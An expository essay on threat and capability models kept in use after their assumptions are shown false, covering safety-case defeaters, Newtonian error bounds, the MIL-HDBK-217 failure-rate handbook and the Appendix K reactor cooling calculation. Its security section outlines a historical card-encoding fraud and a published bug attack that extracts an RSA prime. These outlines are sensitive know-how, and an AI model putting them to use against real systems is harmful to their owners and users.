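# Simplified threat and capability models that stay in use after their assumptions are known to fail

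## What a simplified model is and what it means for one to fail

A simplified model is a description that leaves out or falsifies known features of its object so that people can calculate with it or check a design against it. For example, a structural engineer may treat a steel beam as perfectly elastic. Real steel yields and cracks, but the engineer can solve the equations for an elastic beam by hand. Safety engineers and security teams rely on such models because they have to decide whether a reactor may run or a program may ship long before anyone can describe either completely. Eventually someone shows that one of a model's assumptions is false, and people often keep using the model anyway. This can be reckless, but it can also be sensible, and philosophers of science have written extensively about why deliberate falsehoods work. Telling the two cases apart requires some care about what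 "failed" means.

### Threats, capabilities and safety arguments

A threat model describes who or what may cause harm, and the access, knowledge, resources and permitted actions they have. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the threat model that designers of Internet protocols are supposed to use. Under this model, the computers at either end of a conversation have not been compromised, but the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them and can read, remove, change or forge any packet undetected. Rescorla and Korver write that a threat model identifies the threats designers care about and explicitly excludes others, because a sufficiently determined and well-funded attacker can defeat nearly any system.

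A capability model states what a system or a person can do, often through a proxy measure or a limit. A simple example is "This pump delivers 40 litres a second in water up to 80 °C". The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines capability in the *Glossary of terms* for the draft 2026 edition of its assessment principles. The definition includes the operating limits within which a component can sustain its function, and the circumstances beyond which an assessor should assume permanent degradation. A nuclear engineer who follows it must therefore state the conditions under which a capability claim stops holding.

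A model is conservative when it overstates the danger and non-conservative when it understates it. A fire engineer calculating how long a theatre takes to empty errs conservatively if she assumes a full house, and non-conservatively if she assumes that no exit is blocked. ONR defines conservatism relative to a best estimate, the most accurate answer that analysts can give without deliberate bias. A conservative analysis should fall on the safe side of that estimate, by a margin in proportion to the uncertainty and to how much depends on the figure. More margin is not always better. The Safety Directors' Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide from senior executives of the British nuclear industry, warns that over-conservatisms multiply. If a calculation multiplies five inputs that are each too high by a factor of two, the result is 32 times too high. Non-conservative errors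 tend to be discovered later and in worse circumstances. The RFC Editor's *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* had to assume a more capable eavesdropper after disclosures of real attacks, including classes of attack on which Internet engineers had not concentrated.

Models like these usually serve as premises in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An example is a railway's argument that its trains can always stop before the next signal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development to decommissioning. Researchers are now adapting the practice to AI, with some difficulty. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*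 (2026), the older practice relied on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which generative AI systems lack.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case. Suppose the railway claims that every train stops within 900 metres and cites a series of brake tests. A record of a train that took 1,000 metres is a rebutting defeater, because it attacks the claim itself. Evidence that the test crew's distance meter read short is an undermining defeater, because it attacks the evidence. Evidence that all the tests took place on dry rails is an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the inference from the test results to a claim that also covers wet rails, even if the results are accurate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out this division. A false modelling assumption usually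 gives rise to an undercutting defeater, since the calculation may be correct and still not apply to the real system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim among the grounds for recording a defeater. It also recommends that analysts write down the premises behind their reading of the evidence, so that reviewers can reconsider it when conditions change. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted real defeaters into seven broad categories because analysts had no structured way to search for them.

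On paper, the team must then resolve the defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building such arguments, requires the team either to show by closer analysis that the defeater does not hold, or to change the system or its case to remove it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the rule to AI and specifies that until the team settles the defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe. A team that wants to keep a model with a false assumption must therefore argue that the resulting error is too small to matter for the claim being made. Physics has an unusually clear example of such an argument.

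### Range of validity: the Newtonian example

The range of validity of a model is the set of conditions under which its error stays within the tolerance that a decision needs. Take the kinetic energy of a body of mass m moving at speed v. Newtonian mechanics gives ½mv². Special relativity, which has replaced it as the more accurate theory, gives

K = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1),

where c is the speed of light. Albert Einstein, in his *Princeton Lectures* of 1921, expanded the energy of a moving body in powers of its speed and picked out the classical kinetic energy as the second term, after the energy of the mass at rest. Without that rest energy the series runs

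K = ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + …

The first correction divided by the Newtonian term is (3/4)(v/c)², which for small v/c is the relative error of the Newtonian kinetic energy. This error reaches 1% when v/c = √(0.01 × 4/3), or about 0.115, which is roughly 34,600 kilometres a second. For a satellite in low orbit, moving at about 7.8 kilometres a second, the error is half a part in a billion. For the electrons in an old television tube, which reach about 0.3 of the speed of light, the Newtonian figure is about 7% too low.

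Newtonian mechanics is slightly wrong at every speed above zero, so none of these speeds is a limit of the theory itself. The usable range depends on how much error is acceptable. An engineer who can accept an error of 1% can use the theory up to 0.115c, and one who needs 0.01% must stop at a tenth of that speed. Einstein wrote in *Ideas and Methods* that the higher terms vanish beside the classical one when the square of the speed, divided by the square of the speed of light, is negligible compared with one. This is true, but nobody can apply it without deciding what counts as negligible. Richard Feynman did so in *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* when he corrected the old law that mass never changes: below a hundred miles a second, mass is constant to within one part in a million. The relativistic change at that speed is about a seventh of a part in a million, well within his bound.

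The sign of the error matters as well as its size. Newton's formula underestimates the energy of fast particles. This error is non-conservative for someone designing a shield to stop them, but conservative for someone who must guarantee that a beam delivers at least a certain energy. So it makes little sense to call a model conservative without naming the decision it is used for.

The bound comes from outside the formula, because ½mv² does not contain c and a user cannot work out from it the speed at which to stop using it. A physicist in 1850 could have listed the speeds at which people had tested the formula, but the list would not have shown how large the error was beyond them. The term (3/4)(v/c)² became available only with a successor model, meaning a better-supported model that could replace the old one and be used to measure its error. Relativity had that support, as Einstein cited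 experiments on beta rays, the fast electrons that radioactive substances emit, as confirming its equation of motion with great accuracy. Formal methods for stating the range in which a model is accurate also need something to measure the error against. Many threat models and capability models have no successor of this quality, so their users know where the model has worked but can only guess how wrong it is elsewhere.

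### Four conditions that go by the name of failure

People say a model "has failed" or "is obsolete" in at least four situations. Ownership, permission and evidence can change independently, so a model can be in more than one of these situations at once.

An owner may have withdrawn the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide to calculating how a reactor responds to faults, carries a notice that a revised guide has superseded it. An engineer can learn from this administrative notice which document to cite in new work, but the notice alone doesn't show whether the old methods gave wrong answers.

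A rule-making body may also keep accepting results from a model after experiments or comparison with a successor have shown the model to be wrong. This happened with the prescribed cooling calculation for American reactors. Continued acceptance can be justified, for instance when the model errs on the safe side, but it is not evidence that the model does so.

A model can be false in principle but cause few failures in practice. Newtonian mechanics, as used in construction, is an example. Relativity shows that the theory is wrong, but no bridge has fallen because of it. A low count of failures may mean that the error is tiny, as it is for bridges, or that the model has not yet been used in conditions where it breaks down.

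The Internet threat model is disputed but not refuted. Lazanski (2023), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, objects that it leaves out the security of the end-systems. In a draft of proposed amendments, Arkko and Farrell observe that protocol design has changed a fair amount in nearly twenty years, but they want any change to the text kept brief because every participant in the Internet's standards body, the IETF, has to be able to use it. On an IETF mailing list, in the thread *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, one engineer doubted that concerns such as privacy and the centralisation of information belong in a threat model. The IETF's history of the *Guidelines* (2003) lists errata but no withdrawal. More evidence of hacked computers would not settle the dispute, because Rescorla and Korver already knew that attackers take over end-systems. They left the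 case out because protecting against it is extraordinarily difficult. Their critics reject that decision about scope, which a measurement cannot refute in the way that a measured speed can refute a formula.

### Why an attacker differs from nature

The Newtonian argument for keeping a false model depends on the unstated premise that the things engineers apply the model to do not exploit its errors. Satellites do not speed up because Newton's formula is less accurate at high speed. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction ε of all possible inputs, and that each failure causes a loss L. If inputs are spread roughly evenly, regardless of the model's flaws, the expected loss per input is εL, which is negligible when ε is small enough. An attacker who can choose the input and knows where the model fails will pick an input that makes it fail every time, so the loss per attempt is L, however small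 ε is. The size of ε then matters only because it affects how hard such inputs are to find.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, distinguishes programming Murphy's computer, where the programmer guards against random faults, from programming Satan's computer, where a hostile opponent can alter messages at will. It describes how one of Britain's largest banks confused the two. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframe was busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key to check it. The bank assumed that the encrypted PIN and the account number on a card belonged together. Ordinary wear would hardly ever turn one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact, but a man with a card encoder made that change deliberately. He wrote a stranger's account number on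 his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. He taught the trick to others, at least two criminal trials followed, and the bank moved to checking every transaction online.

The gap between chance and deliberate choice can be far wider than that. In *Bug Attacks*, Biham, Carmeli and Shamir considered a processor that multiplies a single pair of numbers, a and b, incorrectly. A chip that works on 64-bit words has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, too many for any user to check. A random 1,024-bit number, the size they considered for encryption, has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁰ of containing both a and b. A computer generating a billion such numbers a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years on average to produce one that contains both. If failures happen only by chance, as on Murphy's computer, the model "this chip multiplies correctly" is practically true.

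Their attack on RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, needs one message. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who learns p can work out the private key. To save time, many programs decrypt a message twice, once using remainders after division by p and once using remainders after division by q, and then combine the two halves. The square root of n lies between the two primes, so the attacker picks a ciphertext C close to that root, with a and b as its lowest words. Dividing C by the smaller prime, p, leaves a remainder that no longer contains a and b, so that half comes out right. Dividing by the larger prime, q, leaves C unchanged. The program then squares C, which multiplies a by b, and that half comes out wrong. The attacker raises the returned answer to the public exponent and subtracts C. The greatest common divisor of the result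 and n is p.

This attacker needs to know the faulty pair and get the decrypted answer back, and Biham and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had carried out such an attack. Their result shows that 2⁻¹²⁰ was the wrong number to look at, but it is not evidence that ordinary computers leak keys. A threat model states the limits on an attacker's money, knowledge and access. Its range of validity therefore depends on what opponents can and will do, which is harder to bound than a speed.

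A record without failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety against an opponent than against natural conditions. Years without a failure under natural conditions give a fair estimate of ε, as long as the conditions stay the same, but years without a known attack may only mean that nobody has looked for one. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco proposed a protocol for distributing encryption keys in 1982. The protocol had always let anyone who received a message under it pose as the sender until the message's timestamp expired, but, as Anderson and Needham recount, twelve years passed before Martín Abadi noticed.

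Six models that people kept using after learning that an assumption was false can be compared across both kinds of hazard. Three have decades of records left by their users: a military handbook of electronic failure rates, the reactor cooling calculation, and the random oracle of cryptography. The other three come from AI: the attacker who may change each pixel only slightly, the legal threshold for training compute, and the argument that a system is too weak to cause severe harm. Developers and lawmakers still have to decide whether to keep using these three.

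## The military handbook for predicting electronic failures

MIL-HDBK-217 is an American military handbook for estimating, before electronic equipment is built, how often it will fail. It dates from 1961 and had its last technical update in February 1995. Military buyers cited it in contracts for decades, and telephone companies and carmakers adapted it for their own products. Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024) wrote *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. They say that people throughout the industry know the handbook's failure rates are wrong, but that engineers still commonly use them to show that a satellite meets its contract.

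### From one part to a whole board

The handbook's compilers fitted curves to records of field failures to get a base failure rate for each type of part. Engineers often give these rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. The user multiplies the base rate by adjustment factors, each written as π, for conditions such as temperature, voltage, environment and manufacturing quality. For a military-grade ceramic capacitor on a satellite, Kosinski and colleagues start from 2 FIT and multiply by 2.655 for temperature, 1.072 for voltage, 0.5 for space flight and 0.03 for quality, which gives 0.085 FIT. An ordinary commercial capacitor would traditionally get a quality factor of 10 instead of 0.03, making its predicted failure rate 333 times as high.

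This part stress method needs details that designers do not have at the start of a project. For early estimates the handbook has a shorter parts-count method:

λ_board = Σ Nᵢ × λ_G,ᵢ × π_Q,ᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of parts of type i, λ_G,ᵢ is a generic failure rate for that type in the chosen environment, and π_Q,ᵢ is the quality factor. Microchips also get a learning factor, which is 1 for a chip that has been in production for more than two years. The table below applies the formula to a small board in low Earth orbit. It replaces the generic rates with rates from the worked examples of Kosinski and colleagues, which do not yet include the quality factor.

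| Part | N | λ_G (FIT) | π_Q | Contribution (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic capacitor, military grade | 10 | 2.85 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Film resistor, military grade | 10 | 0.595 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Zener diode, military grade | 2 | 1.649 | 1 | 3.30 |
| Fuse | 1 | 9.00 | none (1) | 9.00 |
| USB bridge chip, commercial | 1 | 479.65 | 10 | 4,796.5 |
| Whole board | | | | about 4,810 |

A rate of 4,810 FIT corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 208,000 hours, or nearly 24 years. The one commercial chip accounts for 99.7% of the total. Adding the rates makes sense if the board stops working as soon as any part fails. Converting the sum to a mean time by division also requires every rate to stay constant.

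### What the constant rate hides

If a part has a constant failure rate λ, its probability of surviving to time t is exp(−λt), and a part that has run for ten years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Reliability engineers justify the assumption of a constant rate with the bathtub curve, which first appeared in a 17th-century study of human mortality and was adopted by electronics engineers in the 1940s and 1950s. On this curve the failure rate starts high while defective parts fail, stays flat through the useful life, and climbs as parts wear out. The handbook's rates describe only the flat stretch, so its users have to assume that testing has weeded out the defective parts and that the equipment will be retired before wear-out begins.

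For a part with a mean life of 100,000 hours, the constant-rate model gives a 90.5% chance of surviving to 10,000 hours and a 22.3% chance of reaching 150,000. A Weibull model replaces exp(−λt) with exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the time scale and β sets whether the failure rate falls with age (β below 1), stays constant (β = 1) or rises (β above 1). With β = 3 and the same mean life, η is about 112,000 hours and the survival figures are 99.9% and 9.0%. For this part, the constant-rate model underestimates survival before about 118,500 hours and overestimates it afterwards. A planner using it may pay for backup circuits that a one-year mission does not need, and gets no warning that parts are wearing out when extending the life of an old satellite.

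For a part that fails mainly from manufacturing defects, the constant-rate model errs in the opposite direction early on, overestimating how many parts survive. With a shape parameter of 0.5 and the same mean life, 63.9% of parts reach 10,000 hours, while the model predicts 90.5%. A user therefore can't tell from the mean life alone whether the model is conservative.

*Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, traces the evidence against the assumption of a constant failure rate back to 1961, when tests showed that some electronic systems had failure rates that fell with age. The paper is an appendix to the National Research Council's 2015 report on defence reliability. Supporters of the constant rate dismissed such results as anomalies, and in the 1980s some alleged, without supporting analysis, that critics had manipulated their data. Two industry bodies that had adapted the handbook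 instead extended the bathtub curve's early period of falling failure rates, to 10,000 hours for telephone equipment and 100,000 hours for cars. The second figure is more than eleven years of continuous running, so the constant rate would apply to very little of a car's life.

Kosinski and colleagues take no position on whether modern electronics fail at a constant rate. They report that wear-out has not historically been a problem for electronic parts, even on 15-year missions, so the late error in the example above may seldom have mattered in space. They warn that wear-out may be a problem in newer types of part, and they discuss no prediction tool that models it.

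### Tables that fell behind the parts

The handbook grew out of attempts to make vacuum tubes more reliable, since tubes were the parts that failed most in Second World War electronics. Its predecessor was a report from the Radio Corporation of America, a major maker of tubes. By December 1965 the handbook also covered integrated circuits, with the same failure rate for all of them, 0.4 failures per million hours (400 FIT).

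Later editions made the predicted failure rate depend on a chip's complexity, but chips soon became more complex than those the data covered. When engineers extrapolated the model for a 4K memory chip to a 64K one, they got a predicted mean time between failures of 13 seconds. A new edition in April 1979 was supposed to fix the memory model, though Peter and colleagues call the fix inadequate. Revision F, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), opens with a statement that the department intended to review the handbook periodically to keep it current. The department issued amendments in 1992 and 1995 and then stopped.

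Errors from other extrapolations are harder to spot than the 13 seconds, which nobody was likely to believe. The USB chip in the table above has an assumed 200,000 logic gates, more than the handbook's tables cover, so Kosinski and colleagues fitted a straight line to the tabulated values and extended it. They call the result ridiculous, but it amounts to one failure in nearly 24 years, which would look reasonable to someone with nothing to compare it with. They telephoned the manufacturer, whose own life tests implied 26 FIT in orbit, about 184 times lower than the extrapolated rate.

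A catalogue of standards lists a one-page validation notice from 2022 for the handbook, the US Military's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), and marks it as current. A similar notice for a different standard, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-202H (NOTICE-1), MILITARY STANDARD* (2020), describes that standard as "reviewed and determined to be valid for use in acquisition". If the handbook's notice follows the same form, it renews permission to use the document but does not show that anyone checked the failure rates against modern parts. In October 2024, Kosinski and colleagues still gave February 1995 as the date of the handbook's last update.

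### Predictions against field records

Peter and colleagues collected measured and predicted times between failures for 14 commercial products, most of them aircraft and computer equipment. An audio selector for aircraft lasted 6,706 hours between failures against a prediction of 12,400, a ratio of 0.54. A yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's side-to-side swing, lasted 55,993 hours against a prediction of 4,600, a ratio of 12.2. Twelve of the 14 products did better than predicted, although five of the predictions used the telephone industry's adaptation of the handbook. Peter and colleagues also claim in the text of their appendix that the errors for office computers reached three orders of magnitude, but the ratios in their table are 7.5 and 11.8.

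Predictions for defence systems, by contrast, were too optimistic. Jais, Werner and Das (2013), in *Reliability Predictions*, compared predictions with test results for military programmes and found the predictions highly inaccurate. Peter and colleagues, citing this study, report that the predicted time between failures exceeded the demonstrated time in every case, by factors from 1.2 to 218.

The handbook can be very pessimistic about commercial products and very optimistic about military ones, partly because it counts only the failures of parts. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused 22% and 16% of the failures in electronic systems, and the rest came from design, manufacturing, software and other causes. An engineer can therefore overstate the failure rate of every part on a board and still understate the failure rate of the system, which undermines the common excuse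 that the handbook is at least conservative.

The handbook's stated purpose is to predict the inherent reliability of a mature design, whereas a test of new military equipment will also catch design faults that engineers later remove. This difference in what is measured explains some of the gap between prediction and test, but it does not help a buyer who uses the predicted figure to decide how many spare radios to order.

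### Can the handbook at least rank designs?

The handbook's defenders have long conceded that its absolute figures are poor, but they argue that it gives buyers a common basis for comparing designs because competing suppliers all calculate in the same way. This argument is sound if the errors are roughly uniform, since the better design would still rank first if every prediction were ten times too high.

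The handbook's errors vary widely from part to part. By its rates, the commercial USB chip fails as often as about 80,000 of the table's military-grade resistors combined. With the manufacturer's figure for the chip and an updated one for the resistors, the chip fails only as often as about 440 of them. A designer who used the handbook to choose between a board with one modern chip and a board with a few thousand of these older military parts would pick the less reliable board.

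A 1987 test of candidate radios for the US Army directly checked nine vendors' predictions of the mean time between failures of their radios. Peter and colleagues reprint the results.

| Vendor | Predicted (hours) | Observed (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
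| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Peter and colleagues correctly conclude that the predictions misrank the vendors. Vendor F's radio was the best by a wide margin but was predicted to come fourth. There is still a rank correlation of about 0.54 between the predicted and actual results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, and an Army buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second-best one. But with only nine radios, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, more than one time in ten.

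The predictions do worse when used as a pass mark, as they are in contracts. Under a 2,000-hour requirement, six radios would have qualified, but only two of them achieved 2,000 hours. Vendor C's radio also achieved it but would have been rejected. Vendors D and E both predicted 2,000 hours, yet E's radio failed twelve times as often as D's. A rank correlation test in the larger comparison by Jais and colleagues also showed that the predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

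This evidence counts less against using the handbook to compare versions of one design. Kosinski and colleagues recommend its stress factors for this purpose, for instance to estimate how much running a part cooler or at a lower voltage would improve reliability. Many of the errors in the base rates then cancel because both versions use the same parts. The comparison still depends on the stress factors being right, and critics particularly doubt the temperature factor.

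### Physics of failure and the handbook's descendants

The handbook's main rival, an approach called physics of failure, starts from the ways a part can break. An engineer identifies the likely failure mechanisms and where on the part they would act, chooses a model for each, works out how much materials and conditions vary, and calculates the probability of survival over time. Solder joints, for example, crack from fatigue as the equipment heats and cools, so an engineer needs to know how large and how frequent the temperature swings are. The handbook has an input for steady temperature but none for the swings, so it leads designers to add cooling even where reducing the swings would do more good.

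The two approaches are about the same age. The first symposium on physics of failure was held in 1962, and supporters of the approach later proposed new models for the handbook, but others dismissed these as too complex and unrealistic. A later attempt to improve the chip models failed because the models required figures that manufacturers keep secret, such as the density of defects on a silicon wafer. Peter and colleagues admit that physics-of-failure models have trouble combining many competing mechanisms in a complex system, and that users often don't know the exact conditions a device will meet. They still want the Department of Defense to cancel the handbook and require physics-of-failure models for every major subsystem and critical component. Pecht has published such models since the early 1990s, so the appendix is partly a defense of his own approach. But the panel that wrote the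 main report reached a similar view. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2017) quotes the panel's recommendation that developers should use physics-of-failure methods because the handbook and those derived from it have "grave deficiencies".

The handbook has many descendants, including Telcordia SR-332 for telephone equipment, 217Plus from a US defence information centre, the Chinese military's GJB/Z 299, and FIDES, which French aerospace and defence companies developed. Most use newer data than the original, and FIDES also takes account of failure mechanisms. Newer data do help. In one study of cooling fans, which Peter and colleagues cite, the military handbook was wrong by 469% to 663% and Telcordia's version by 70% to 300%. But Peter and colleagues object that every descendant keeps the constant failure rate in some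 form, so updating the tables doesn't fix the basic fault.

Some large users gave up the handbook. General Motors barred it in 1996, and a 2011 Army regulation forbade it in solicitations because it could lead to misleading predictions. Yet in a 2008 survey by a naval engineering centre, 80% of respondents said they still used it.

### The Aerospace Corporation's alternative

Contracts keep the handbook in use even when they don't name it. According to Kosinski and colleagues, a satellite contract often specifies reliability as a single figure, the probability that the satellite will still work at the end of its design life. To calculate that figure, the contractor needs a failure rate for every part, and the handbook provides one from very little data. The Department of Defense had already tried to stop buyers from demanding the handbook. The scope note in NPFC's *Reliability Prediction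 of Electronic Equipment* (1995) states that the handbook is for guidance only and that contractors need not comply with a contract that cites it as a requirement. They must still produce the reliability figure, however. In the military programmes that Jais and colleagues studied, developers kept using the handbook because they knew it, it fitted every system, and it took no extra analysis or expertise.

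Kosinski and colleagues therefore propose an order in which engineers should look for failure rates:

1. Records from equipment in orbit, or from similar operation at sea or in the air, if there are enough hours.
2. Life tests on the ground, by the manufacturer or an independent laboratory, on parts that match those in the design.
3. A calculation from a handbook, with corrections if it is MIL-HDBK-217.
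4. Data on similar parts or the judgement of experts, mainly for early work or where no handbook covers the technology.

An engineer may change the order if a lower source is better for a particular part, and should update the prediction as new data arrive. One connector had accumulated more than two billion hours on GPS satellites without a failure, which gave a rate of 0.41 FIT. Kosinski and colleagues keep the old handbook in the third step because they think its models for capacitors, resistors and diodes are still physically reasonable. In their flowchart, they also suggest another handbook, IEC TR 62380, which its publisher has withdrawn.

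They tried the method on an imaginary satellite board with 100 parts. Predicted failure rates changed little where the handbook's data are strongest, with a military-grade resistor going from 0.060 to 0.059 FIT. But a fuse fell from 9.0 to 0.25 FIT, and a commercial transistor from about 64 to 0.8. The rate for the whole board fell from about 20,800 to 189.5 FIT. At constant failure rates, that raises its predicted chance of surviving ten years from 16% to 98%, which could decide whether a company may bid with commercial parts.

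Kosinski and colleagues take the hundredfold difference as strong support for modern methods, but it is weaker evidence about the typical part than it appears. Four copies of the USB chip make up 92% of the old total, and without them the ratio falls to about 19. For nine of the other chips, the "old" figure is exactly ten times the new one, which suggests that someone multiplied the new figure by the handbook's quality factor instead of using its chip model. In a few rows, the old and new values are swapped.

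The new figures also have weaknesses. Many come from life tests in which no part failed, and the usual estimate in that case is 0.916 divided by the hours of testing, after a correction for the extra heat used to speed up the test. It depends only on the size of the test and on an assumption about how much heat accelerates failure. Kosinski and colleagues checked a manufacturer's claim of 27 FIT for a memory chip by running 150 chips hot for a month. None failed, the formula gave 27.2 FIT, and they took the match as confirmation. But testing twice as many chips without a failure would have given 13.6 FIT. If the heat correction is right, the test shows little more than that the true rate is unlikely to exceed about three times the manufacturer's figure.

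The board comparison measures the difference between two predictions, since nobody has built the board. Kosinski and colleagues leave for future work the more telling test of comparing the old and new predictions with the actual failures of a satellite programme that has been in orbit for some time.

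## The prescribed calculation for loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor

The failure-rate handbook errs in both directions, but in 1974 American regulators wrote a calculation for reactor accidents that was meant to err only by overstating the danger. Appendix K to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations sets out the equations, data and assumptions for calculating how hot the fuel gets when a reactor loses its cooling water. By 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had confirmed that the calculated temperatures were much too high. It kept the calculation with no end date, and plants may still use it.

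### The accident and the limits

In a typical power reactor, pellets of uranium oxide sit inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding, and water flows past the tubes at high pressure. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the current rule, covers every break up to a complete severing of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fission products keep giving off heat, at 5% to 6% of full power one second after shutdown. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, the water first blows out of the vessel, then emergency pumps and tanks refill the bottom of the vessel, and finally the water rises through the core again, where the fuel heats up until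 the water reaches it.

Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water arrives. The rule, known as 10 CFR 50.46, therefore sets five criteria for the calculated accident:

- The cladding stays at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
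- The reaction produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can cool.
- The system can remove heat for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) explains that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for the fourth criterion. Calculating a temperature is much easier than predicting whether thousands of brittle tubes will stay standing.

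### What Appendix K prescribes

eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* prescribes what an analyst must assume, starting with the reactor's condition before the pipe breaks. The reactor is assumed to have been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case the instruments read low, and with the least favourable distribution of power that its operating rules allow. The analyst must also assume that the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment happens at the same time as the accident. To calculate the heat from fission products, the analyst uses a draft standard that the American Nuclear Society proposed in October 1971, assumes that the reactor has been running forever, and multiplies the result by 1.2.

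For the reaction between zirconium and steam, Appendix K requires an equation that Louis Baker and Louis Just published in 1962:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ t exp(−45,500/RT)

Here w is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, t is the time in seconds, T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. Because w grows with the square root of time, the reaction slows as the oxide layer thickens, but it speeds up steeply with temperature. On the outside of a tube with walls 0.57 millimetres thick, it consumes 17% of the metal in about 35 minutes at 1,100 °C and in 11 minutes at the limit of 1,204 °C. At that limit the equation gives about 30% more consumed metal than the one Cathcart and Pawel fitted to later measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The analyst must also assume that the steam never runs short and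 that, once a tube bursts, the reaction occurs on the inside as well.

The rules on heat transfer require assumptions that are more openly false. Water removes heat very well while it boils in small bubbles on a surface, but above a certain heat flux a film of steam covers the surface and cooling drops sharply. Once the calculation predicts this film at some point on a fuel rod during the first stage of the accident, the analyst may not assume that bubble boiling resumes there until the core refloods, even if the calculated conditions would justify it. If the water then rises through the core at less than an inch a second, the analyst must assume that only steam cools the rods. For some pipe breaks, the analyst must also subtract all the emergency water injected while escaping steam might still carry it out of the vessel.

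Prescribing pessimistic assumptions is one way to bound a model. Regulators could not settle the physics in 1974, but they could check whether an analyst had followed the rules. However, the calculated temperature includes dozens of exaggerations whose combined size is unknown, along with any errors in the opposite direction.

### How much the decay heat is overstated

NRC's *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K* quantifies one of the calculation's exaggerations, the decay heat. It compares the prescribed heat with the Society's 1994 standard and with ORIGEN, a program that calculates the heat from first principles and basic nuclear data. The table gives the heat as a percentage of the reactor's operating power.

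| Time after shutdown | Appendix K | 1994 standard, plus two standard deviations | ORIGEN best estimate | Appendix K ÷ ORIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 4.338 | 3.558 | 3.03 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 seconds | 2.518 | 2.244 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.331 | 1.167 | 0.988 | 1.35 |

For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the cooling system has to remove 130 megawatts at 100 seconds according to Appendix K and 91 according to ORIGEN. The successor standard needs a much smaller margin for its own uncertainty, so the Appendix K figure is still 22% higher than the successor's.

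The multiplier of 1.2 accounts for only about half of the excess over ORIGEN. It covers the largest upward error in the 1971 draft's table of uncertainties for about the first four months after shutdown. Without the multiplier, the prescribed heat at 100 seconds would still be 19% above the best estimate. Part of the remaining excess comes from assuming endless operation, which lets long-lived fission products build up to levels that real fuel never reaches. The staff concluded that such choices by the user matter more than the uncertainty in the data.

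They proposed to keep the old standard in Appendix K but also allow plants to use the 1994 one. NRC's *Rulemaking petitions* describes an earlier request from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to allow a newer standard as an option. In August 2026 Appendix K still prescribed the 1971 draft.

### The choice since 1988

The NRC's 1988 amendment (Federal Register, 1988) let plants replace the prescribed calculation with a realistic one. Analysts who use a realistic calculation must compare their model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile of the calculated distribution as meeting this standard.

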